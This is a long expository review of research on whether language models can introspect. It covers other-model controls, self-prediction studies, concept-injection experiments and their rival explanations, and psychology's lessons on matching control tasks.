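|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
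| Choose between two last words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Judge one sentence at a time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Choose the better of two sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The high correlations for word prediction probably depend little on whether the model understands the question. In that task, the simple question and the instruction both end with the unfinished sentence, so a model can continue the text without using the request. The complex question removes this shortcut by putting the request last, and the correlation drops.

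The correlations compare the strength of the preferences, and the direct preference also depends on things like how rare a word is. A model could choose the right sentence both ways in every pair and still show a weak correlation, so the low values in the last two rows don't mean that the methods usually disagreed about which sentence was grammatical. The accuracy scores are better evidence that questions can fail to reveal a model's grammatical knowledge. With few exceptions, the models did best under direct measurement, and every model that was above chance on the prompted judgments did better when it saw both sentences together.

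Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompted question doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammar. Other researchers had already concluded from prompts that a model lacked some knowledge of language. One group asked GPT-3 about rare constructions and decided that it didn't understand even common words.

Direct measurement works better than prompting only for the models of that period and for smaller ones since. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters still judged grammar better under direct measurement, while larger models did better when prompted.

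### Privileged access and the other-model control

A correct judgment doesn't show that the model consulted its own probabilities. It may have learned from its training text that "every child" takes a singular verb, and any other model could have learned the same.

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special knowledge people have of their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example: people know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from outward signs. A language model would have privileged access to a fact about itself if it could report that fact more reliably than an outside observer with the same evidence.

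Song and colleagues tested for privileged access with an other-model control. They compared a model's answer with its own probabilities and with another model's, keeping the question and answer the same. If model A draws on its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match model B's. The control difference is the match with B minus the match with A, so privileged access would make it negative.

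For two sentences S₁ and S₂, the direct preference is:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The prompted preference compares the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Prompt p₁ lists S₁ first and prompt p₂ lists S₂ first:

ΔMeta = ½[log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁) + log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)]

Averaging over the two orders cancels any habit of answering "1". The researchers then calculated the correlation between A's ΔMeta and B's ΔDirect across all the sentence pairs, for every combination of models A and B from a set of 21 open-weight models. These came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters.

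### Why similarity matters

Suppose A is a Llama model with 405 billion parameters and B is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. A's answers will probably match A's probabilities better than B's, even without privileged access, because A learned both its explicit knowledge of grammar and its writing habits from the same text. We should expect some advantage with any pair of models, because a model is always more similar to itself than to another model.

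A nearly identical model makes a stricter control. The OLMo family includes sibling models trained on the same data in a different order. If one model's answers match its sibling's probabilities as closely as they match its own, they give no evidence that the model had special information about itself.

The main grammar test used 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs, those on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. A second experiment tested which of two words models preferred as the end of a text, using 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random word sequences. The last two sets have no correct answers, so prompted and direct preferences can't agree merely because both are right.

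The next table gives the average correlations for the OLMo models, calculated from the published regressions. The middle column covers both siblings and OLMo models of a different size.

| Items | With another OLMo model's probabilities | With the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 pairs | 0.145 | 0.134 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | 0.363 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| News | 0.395 | 0.398 |
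| Nonsense sentences | 0.155 | 0.161 |
| Random words | 0.180 | 0.188 |

The model's own probabilities have an advantage in five of the six rows, but it is never larger than 0.008 or statistically significant.

A very similar control can also hide privileged access, however. Suppose A's answers do come from its own probabilities, plus some unrelated noise. Then:

correlation with B's probabilities = correlation with A's own probabilities × similarity of A and B

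Here similarity is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences. If A's answers correlate at 0.134 with its own probabilities and its similarity to a sibling is 0.95, their expected correlation with the sibling's probabilities is 0.127. That gap of 0.007 is about the same size as the gaps in the table, so comparisons with siblings alone can't rule out privileged access.

Less similar models provide a more informative check. Across all 21 models, a model's answers to the 294 pairs correlated at about 0.13 with its own probabilities and at about 0.10 with those of models from other families. The published regressions imply that the similarity between models from different families was only about 0.2 on these pairs. If the answers had come from the model's own probabilities, their correlation with other families' probabilities should have been about 0.03. The answers must therefore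 mostly reflect knowledge that the models share. This supports Song and colleagues' conclusion that they found no evidence of privileged access, though privileged access could still make a small contribution.

The wording of the questions is another reason for caution, because only three of the eight grammar prompts asked what the model itself would produce. The other five asked whether a sentence was grammatical, acceptable or better English, and a model can answer those properly without using information about its own behavior. The main results average over all eight prompts, so they could dilute an effect that appears only when the question is about the model.

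### Reports of sampling temperature

The same control can test reports about a model's settings. Sampling temperature determines how randomly the sampler picks the next token from the model's probabilities. At low temperatures it nearly always picks the most probable tokens, while at high temperatures it often picks unlikely ones. The setting takes effect only after the model has done its calculations, so the model has no direct access to it.

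Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report. They used the examples to illustrate this definition and did not measure how often such reports are accurate.

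In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too weak. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and later shows them the thermometer, the person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read it. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must give more reliable information than a third party could get from any process that uses the same amount of computation or less.

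In the first experiment, four GPT and Gemini models were asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or simply a sentence, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The topic mattered less, though three of the four models reported high temperatures more often for fictional creatures than for elephants.

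The second experiment added the other-model control. A model judged its own temperature after writing a sentence, and other models judged that temperature from the same prompt and sentence. Neither kind of judgment was more accurate than guessing. Privileged access should have raised the self-reports above chance even if the other models could only guess, so a floor effect can't explain why the self-reports had no advantage.

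The comparison wasn't quite even, because the models wrote their self-reports at the temperature under test, while the outside judges always ran at temperature 0. High temperatures can make an answer erratic, which may have lowered the self-report scores. A fairer test would save the text and have every model judge it at the same low temperature. The model that wrote the text could still have an advantage in principle, because it could detect words to which it had assigned low probabilities.

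### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) got a very different result with the other-model control in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of their response to a given prompt. If a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The models had to answer without written reasoning.

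Before fine-tuning (further training), the models did about as well as a program that always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. For each one, they also fine-tuned a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, so that both predictors had the same evidence. The table shows accuracy on types of prompt that were not in the training data.

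| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, yet Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did. Testing both directions makes it possible to separate an advantage in predicting oneself from general skill:

average own-model advantage = ½[(48.5 − 31.8) + (49.4 − 36.6)] = 14.75 points

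A generally more skilled predictor would score higher on both targets, so that advantage cancels out in this average. More data didn't close the gap either. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% as it learned from more examples.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with the early part of the calculation working out what the response would be and the later part extracting the requested property. This would explain why the models failed on longer responses, such as when they had to predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write. Presumably they couldn't work out an entire review before giving a one-word answer.

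The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would change its answer under pressure, such as a user asking, "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Both did much better than the 50% baseline, so an outside model can evidently learn this tendency from examples.

### Why the results can differ

Training is the most obvious difference. The grammar and temperature studies used models that had not been trained to report on themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models were also poor at it before fine-tuning. A model may contain information about itself but be unable to use it in an answer until it is trained to.

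The questions also differ in how easily a model could answer them by simulating itself. A hypothetical question about a response includes the original prompt, so the model can begin working out the response as usual. A question about which of two sentences the model would be more likely to write is harder to answer this way, because the model would have to combine the probabilities of all the tokens in each sentence and compare the totals, which it never has to do when it writes.

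Similar training is a third possible reason for the advantage. Llama and GPT-4o come from different developers, so Binder and colleagues' control doesn't test how well a close relative of Llama could predict Llama's behavior. Fine-tuning a sibling model on the same examples would help test this. If the sibling predicted Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, the advantage would come from similar training rather than from access to Llama's own states.

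Another of their experiments comes close to such a test. After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, the researchers changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, without any questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The model therefore predicted itself better than it predicted its earlier version, although the two differed only by this additional training. But the training may have made both its responses and its predictions more like Claude's, without one depending on the other. Testing a different model with the same additional training would help rule this out.

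Even if self-simulation is real, it may not count as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can extract a property from a response it is calculating anyway, without representing the calculation. Self-prediction also shouldn't qualify under the stricter definition from the temperature study, because anyone who can run Llama can give it the original prompt and read the second character, which takes less computation and is more reliable than asking for a prediction. Song, Lederman and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues' result as evidence of privileged access.

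*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which mainly studies reports about altered activations, takes an intermediate position. It accepts that models are better at predicting themselves and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts, but it finds no evidence in these results that models are aware of how they process information.

### Mixed results in 2026

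Later studies have used the other-model control on more practical questions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the answer. Each model was trained on the same kind of data about itself and about the other. For both models, the other model's predictions were as good as the model's own. Both are much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

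*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different method, measuring how well an explanation of a model's answer helps to predict that model's behaviour on other questions. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when the other models were stronger. Some of the models could draw on their own written reasoning, which might account for the advantage, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning. Because the outside explanations came from other families, the advantage could still be due to a model being more similar to itself than to the models it was compared with.

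Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark with nine types of question about a model's own behaviour. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading addition to a maths problem would not change their answers. The addition changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials and Gemini's in all ten.

Zeng and colleagues score a model by how much better it does than a simple rule based on its overall behaviour, such as always giving the most common answer. Their training improved these scores but didn't produce a consistent own-model advantage. In some comparisons, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Zeng and colleagues suggest that general ability matters at least as much as being the model predicted. But a stronger outside predictor can hide a real own-model advantage, so comparisons need to average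 over both directions, as with Llama and GPT-4o. One pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did show an own-model advantage when the models estimated how likely an edit was to change their answers.

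## Reports of altered internal states: control questions and rival explanations

To score a model's answer about itself, a tester needs to know the right answer, and for most questions about a model's internal state nobody does. In concept injection, researchers get around this problem by altering the model's internal state themselves, then asking the model whether it notices anything.

Altering a model's internal state can also change its answer for reasons unrelated to whether the model detects the alteration. For example, an injection may only make "yes" more likely. The main danger here is mistaking that effect for self-knowledge, whereas with self-describing sentences it was attributing a failure to count to self-reference.

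### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised the test in 2025 and described it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal state after the prompt "Tell me about bread." and subtracted the average state for other words. The result is a concept vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. Lindsey then added it to the model's state at one layer:

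new state = old state + strength × concept vector

In the prompt, an experimenter explains that "thoughts" can be planted in the model's network and that this will happen on half of the trials. The experimenter then asks whether the model notices such a thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model responds. In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

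To count as a success, a response had to claim detection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Opus 4.1 did best of the models tested, succeeding on about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. This was at the most favourable strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the model).

### What the trials without injection rule out

The simplest control is the same prompt with no injection. If the model were playing along with the experimenter, it would report injected thoughts here too. The standard Claude models never did so in 100 trials, so the true rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. Playing along therefore can't account for a 20% success rate.

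A low false-alarm rate is less impressive in a model that nearly always denies having thoughts. Some Claude variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms. So did models without chat training, which named injected concepts no more often than they raised false alarms.

Lindsey also tested two less obvious explanations. Injecting "bread" might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still reported a detection in 18% of 50 trials. Alternatively, any large disturbance might produce such reports. Opus 4.1 reported nothing until random vectors were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual strength, and even then it reported a detection in only 9 of 100 trials.

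### Does injection raise "yes" answers in general?

None of these controls shows what the injection does to other questions. If it makes "yes" more likely everywhere, the model will appear to detect injected thoughts without registering anything about its own state. To test this, researchers inject the same vector while asking an unrelated question and compare the two changes:

specific effect = rise in "yes" on the injection question − rise in "yes" on the control question

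Lindsey found that injection did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the check on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked 20 questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" in 15,000 trials per model, injecting the ten concepts that each model had detected most often. Among the questions that each model answered "no" without injection, only one drew many false "yes" answers: "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" for Qwen (22.7%) and "Do snakes have eyelids?" for Llama (11.2%).

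Other tests of open-weight models were less favourable. *Introspection or entropy?* compares the shift towards "yes" on the injection question with the shift on unrelated factual questions and concludes that current open models don't meet its conditions for introspection. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises the same doubt about apparent success on yes/no questions in Llama-3.1-8B.

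*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed comparison, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the injection couldn't act directly on the answer. They measured the probability of "yes" instead of collecting answers. With a plain question, injection raised that probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

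| Type of question | Largest change in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Was a concept injected? | 39.1 points |
| Clear factual questions | Under 0.2 points |
| Matters of opinion, such as pineapple on pizza | 8.0 points |
| Confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids | 25.8 points |

The tiny change on clear factual questions is weak evidence against a general bias toward "yes". Injection could multiply the odds of "yes" equally on every question, and a floor effect would hide the change on the factual ones. A rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds by about 82. If a factual question starts at 0.001%, the same multiplication raises it only to about 0.08%.

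The questions on matters of opinion are a better test. Multiplying the odds by 82 would take a question from 50% to almost 99%, but these questions moved by at most 8 points. An equal push on every question doesn't fit the results unless most of these questions were individually already near 0% or 100%. Lederman and Mahowald also looked at the balance between "yes" and "no" inside their models before the final layer. On the unrelated questions, injection mostly shifted that balance towards "no".

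The results for the confusing questions are harder to dismiss. Under several of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' 24 prompts, injection changed the answers to these questions more than the answers about injection. Injection may therefore disturb any answer the model gives with low confidence, which probably includes its answers about injected thoughts.

The direction of the change also depended on the prompt. When a poetic text about attention replaced the explanatory document, injection made "yes" less likely. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 75.2% accuracy without any document and 37.9% with the explanatory one. Accuracy below 50% means the model was more likely to report an injection when there was none than when there was one. If a model could reliably detect its own state, a background document shouldn't reverse its answers.

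### Control questions with the same framing

Questions about penguins and diamonds lack the injection question's story about an experimenter who intervenes on half of the trials, and this story could make a disturbed model more likely to answer yes. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote control questions with the same framing. In one, the experimenter offers to give the model, on half of the trials, the feeling of having hands, then asks whether it has hands it can feel. Another asks whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

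False "yes" answers were much more frequent here. With injection at layer 30 at the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of coherent responses and said "yes" to the cow question in 16.3%. Without injection, it always answered the cow question correctly. For comparison, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9% of coherent responses at layer 30, averaged over strengths.

The cow question is probably the better measure of bias, because the model's own state has no bearing on the answer. A model that registered something odd about its own state might misdescribe it as the feeling of having hands. Bias of this size could account for a substantial part of Qwen's reports at layer 30, but not all of them.

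In a third control, Qwen or Llama read a transcript of the experiment and judged whether the model in the transcript had received an injection, while the researchers injected a concept into the reading model. The reading model had no evidence about the other model, so it should not have reported an injection. At many layers, however, it reported injections about as often as when the question was about itself, which suggests that its reports about itself at those layers also reflected a bias.

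At some early layers, models reported injections in themselves much more often than in another model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. But the prompt about the other model included a transcript that made it much longer than the original prompt. When they added the same transcript to the question about the model itself, models reported injections in themselves only about as often as in another model, so most of the gap apparently came from prompt length.

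Lederman and Mahowald then wrote a short prompt about another model. Reports of injections in the other model rose sharply, but often stayed below the model's reports of injections in itself. The remaining gap favours direct access, but the short prompt adds another confound because it introduces a second AI speaker in an unfamiliar chat format. They say they are less confident in their original interpretation.

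### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lindsey's success rate combines two abilities, since the model has to report an injection and also name the concept:

success rate = detection rate × share of detections with the right concept

At layer 30, Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7% of injections and named the right concept in 12.9% of trials, so about 41% of its detections came with a correct name. The naming may not require self-knowledge. Injecting a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to write "bread", so a model that detected only that something was wrong could begin "I detect a thought about" and then complete the sentence with "bread".

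Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts.

| Model | False alarms | Detection, lowest to highest layer average | Correct concept, lowest to highest layer average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0 of 30 | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 of 50 | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a change but not its content, which they fill in with a default guess.

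The wrong guesses are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the program that graded the answers was instructed to be very lenient and accept any related word, such as "cold" for "snow". Near misses counted as correct, so the remaining wrong guesses were bound to be mostly unrelated to the injected concept. The preference for "apple" shows that Qwen often had no usable information about the content, but it doesn't rule out some information on the trials where the model answered correctly.

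The researchers got better evidence by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to respond. Qwen still reported injections nearly as often. But with injection at layer 50 or later, it mentioned the right concept much less often, which the researchers measured by searching for the exact word instead of using the lenient grader. Much of the correct naming evidently depended on the vector acting on the model's words as it wrote them. The timing also fits this explanation, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the response on average, while correct ones took from 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

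Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about which concept had been injected. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected earlier. In the model's late layers, under the best of the 24 prompts, the correct number had a probability of 99.9% for "programming", 89% for "death" and 86% for "truth". The correct number was never the most probable answer for "cats" or "bread". A random disturbance wouldn't produce this pattern.

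Lederman and Mahowald object that this result doesn't distinguish recognising a concept from being pushed towards it. Injecting "death" could leave traces that make the model more likely to choose "death" from any list. A simple control would show the model the same nine concepts and ask for its favourite. If it still chose "death", its choice in the original test would not be evidence that it had recognised the injection.

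### Putting the concept in the prompt instead

A model that passes all the controls so far might be detecting anything unusual, whether or not it comes from an injection. In an experiment with only normal and injected trials, "my state was altered" and "something is odd" are true on the same trials, so the scores can't distinguish them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel added trials that push the model towards a concept with text instead of an injection. The prompt in these trials opens with about twenty lines such as "You can't stop thinking about olives".

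The researchers first had the models choose between two answers, an injected thought or no injected thought. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B came closest to the pattern in Claude, with few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections, but both also reported injections when the researchers had changed only the prompt. The table shows how often three other models reported an injected thought.

| Model | No intervention | Injection | Prompt only |
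|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injected thought far more often after the obsessive prompt than after a real injection. This isn't clearly a mistake. Someone had visibly tried to plant an idea, and of the two answers Gemma could give, "an injected thought" was the closer description.

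The researchers therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance. The next table shows its answers to a more conversational wording.

| What the researchers did | Answered "control" | Answered "thought injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
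| Changed only the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama answered "thought injection" more often after an injection than after a prompt change. But it was also more likely to report any intervention at all after an injection (78% compared with 45%), perhaps because the injection was a stronger disturbance. When it reported an intervention, it chose "thought injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a prompt change. The rates also varied a good deal between concepts, so Llama showed at best a slight ability to tell the two apart.

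The choice of layer may have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues used the layer where each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. A change that early is close to a change in the text itself. In Claude, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. A fairer test would also report the three-option results for injections at later layers.

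There is some evidence against the idea that any oddity in the conversation can make a model report an injected thought. In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the name of a concept, so that it appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. Neither Qwen nor Llama reported an injected thought unless there was also an injection. However, one stray word is a much weaker oddity than twenty lines about olives, and these were different models.

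### The best case for limited introspection

Critics are testing a modest claim. Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable", allows that the mechanism may be shallow, and makes no claim about subjective experience. The strongest evidence for the ability may come from a different experiment, whose prompts don't mention injected thoughts.

Lindsey showed a Claude model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector before the forced answer, Opus 4 and 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting a random concept had less effect, and injecting "bread" afterwards, during the question about the model's intention, had no similar effect.

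A general bias towards "yes" can't easily explain why both the concept and the timing mattered. Detecting oddities can't easily explain this either, because it should have made the model more likely to reject the forced word. Lindsey suggests that the model uses a record of what it was about to say.

A simpler possible explanation is that the injection made the sentence itself seem related to bread. The model would then accept the word as a sensible response, without consulting any earlier intention. Lindsey checked that the models could still copy out the sentence. This shows that they could read its words, but not that the sentence had kept its usual associations.

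The two groups that ran the most careful controls on open models draw different conclusions, partly because they define introspection differently. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models seem able to introspect, in the limited sense of detecting that something has changed. They compare this with an influential psychological theory from 1977, which holds that people notice something happening in their minds and then make up an explanation.

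Singh and colleagues require the report to come from a representation of the model's own state. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in its internal state became unusually large. It would have privileged access to that fact and would often be right, but nobody would call it introspective. By this standard, a perfect score on the three-option test wouldn't be enough to show introspection. Researchers would also have to find out how the model produces its reports.

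Philosophers and psychologists don't agree on a definition of introspection either. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some link human introspection closely to consciousness, while others think it is an elaborate illusion.

### The dispute in December 2026

The most recent attempt to explain these results is Shiller's *LLM Introspection*, published on December 4, 2026. Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models, tested explanations that don't involve introspection, and looked at how much models' trained denials of having mental states affect their answers.

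Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which weakens the case for introspection in general. The question remains open because only developers can access the internal states of the models most likely to have the ability. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Claude for the same reason.

Failures in open models therefore don't refute Lindsey's findings about Opus 4.1. But if open models can produce similar reports for other reasons, Claude's reports are no longer good evidence on their own. Shiller argues that researchers with special access must now show that their models are different. Anthropic could start with the two controls that were hardest for open models, both of which are missing from Lindsey's published controls: prompt-only trials with three options, and false claims framed in the same way as the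 injection question.

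## Designing paired items and reading the difference

A control is useful only if it closely matches the test item. Psychologists learned this decades before anyone tested language models, first in studies of psychiatric patients and then in studies of young children. In both fields, researchers published many results before critics noticed that the studies compared tasks that differed in more than one way.

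### Differential deficit

People with schizophrenia tend to do worse than others on almost every task. To test whether a particular ability is impaired, researchers look for a differential deficit, meaning that patients fall further behind on one task than on another. Baron and Treiman (1980), in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes*, describe the usual design. An experimental task depends on the ability of interest, a control task measures the other influences on performance, and the groups should differ more on the experimental task.

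In 1973 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman pointed out that this result can appear without any special impairment. As they explain in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1984), a generally weaker group falls furthest behind on tasks that have a wide spread of scores and high reliability, meaning that they rank the same people in much the same order each time. Tasks of medium difficulty tend to have these properties.

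A simple calculation shows the effect of difficulty. Suppose that success depends only on a solver's general ability and the difficulty of the item:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

| Task | Solver with ability 0 | Solver with ability 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty −3) | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| Middling (difficulty 0.5) | 38% | 62% | 24 points |

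The formula contains only one ability, so the weaker solver has no special problem with the second task. It appears to have one because the easy task allows only a small difference between the solvers.

Language models also differ in general ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the separate capabilities researchers extract from benchmark scores using psychologists' statistical models often largely reflect model size. A small model may therefore have a larger control difference than a big one without having any special problem with self-reference. Measuring the control difference within one model avoids this problem, but the self-referential version may still be harder for a reason unrelated to self-reference.

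Chapman and Chapman (1973) recommend matching the tasks on reliability and on the average and spread of item difficulty, using only healthy people. If researchers included patients when matching difficulty, they could remove the deficit they were looking for. A tester of self-reference could similarly use human volunteers, adjusting the controls until people find them as hard as the self-referential items. Any remaining difference in a model would then be a problem that people don't share. But this matching would be a mistake in a test of whether self-reference makes a task harder for anyone, because it hides any difficulty people have with self-reference.

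Matching also needs enough data. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* compares how well a verbal and a spatial memory task can reveal differences by multiplying the variance of each task's scores by its reliability. The results were 33.36 for the verbal task and 49.25 for the spatial one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the researchers treated the tasks as equivalent. But the study had only 24 participants and the gap was nearly 50%, so the lack of significance is poor evidence of equivalence.

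### False beliefs and outdated photographs

In the false-belief task, a child hears that Sally put a ball in a basket and went outside, and that Anne then moved the ball to a box. The tester asks where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds correctly choose the basket, while three-year-olds usually choose the box. In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith reported that autistic children also tend to fail, and suggested that they have a specific difficulty understanding other minds.

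Saxe (2008) explains in *1985 paper on the theory of mind* why this conclusion needed a control. A child may understand Sally's belief but be unable to resist pointing to the ball's real location. The control should therefore be just as difficult but not involve anyone's thoughts.

*On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989) introduced a candidate control. An actor photographs an object in one place, and someone then moves the object. Before seeing the picture, the child is asked, "In the picture, where is the object?" Preschoolers found this task no easier than the false belief task, which suggested that they had trouble with representations in general.

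Autistic participants did much better on photograph tasks than on belief tasks. *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism* (Peterson and Siegal, 2000) describes a 1991 experiment by Susan Leekam and Josef Perner with 15 autistic teenagers, in which 27% passed the belief task and 14 of the 15 passed the photograph task. In a 1992 study by Leslie and Laila Thaiss, 23% of autistic children passed the belief task and the vast majority passed the photograph task. If the photograph task was a good control, their difficulty was specific to mental states.

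But a "false" photograph correctly shows where the object was when someone took the picture, whereas Sally has a false belief about where the ball is now. The tasks therefore differ in two ways: the belief task involves a mind and a misrepresentation, and the photograph task involves neither.

Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, gave both tasks to 66 children aged three and four. A doll called Judy changed her dress after a friend had seen her or after a camera had taken her picture.

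| | Passed photograph task | Failed photograph task |
|---|---|---|
| Passed belief task | 21 | 16 |
| Failed belief task | 12 | 17 |

Similar numbers of children passed each task, 37 for the belief task and 33 for the photograph task. But only 21 passed both, when about 18 or 19 would have done so if the two results were unrelated. Two tasks can be equally hard on average even when different children fail them for different reasons.

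Perner and colleagues then found a way to help with only one of the tasks. When they made children look at the back of the photograph while answering, correct answers rose from 35% to 67%. Making them look at the person with the false belief raised correct answers only from 28% to 33%. The researchers concluded that children sometimes lost track of whether the photograph question was about the picture or the real scene, but that this wasn't their main problem with beliefs. A similar comparison could help with language models. If listing the words of the relevant sentence improves a model's score on the controls but not on the self-referential items, the two versions probably fail for different reasons.

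The experiment also showed that matching the wording of two questions can create a new problem by making one of them much stranger. The researchers asked some children the parallel questions "In the photo, what is on Peter's shirt?" and "In Mary's head, what is on Peter's shirt?" Only 8% of answers to the second question were correct, compared with 53% for "What does Mary think is on Peter's shirt?"

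### False signs as a closer match

A signpost, like a belief, can be wrong about the present. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* (Leekam, 2016) describes a task in which an arrow points to an ice cream van at the playground, the van moves to the church, and the tester asks where the sign shows the van to be. In typically developing children, performance on this task correlates strongly with performance on the false-belief task, even after researchers account for age and scores on the photograph task. Training on the sign task can also improve performance on the false-belief task, and vice versa, but training does not transfer between the false-belief and photograph tasks.

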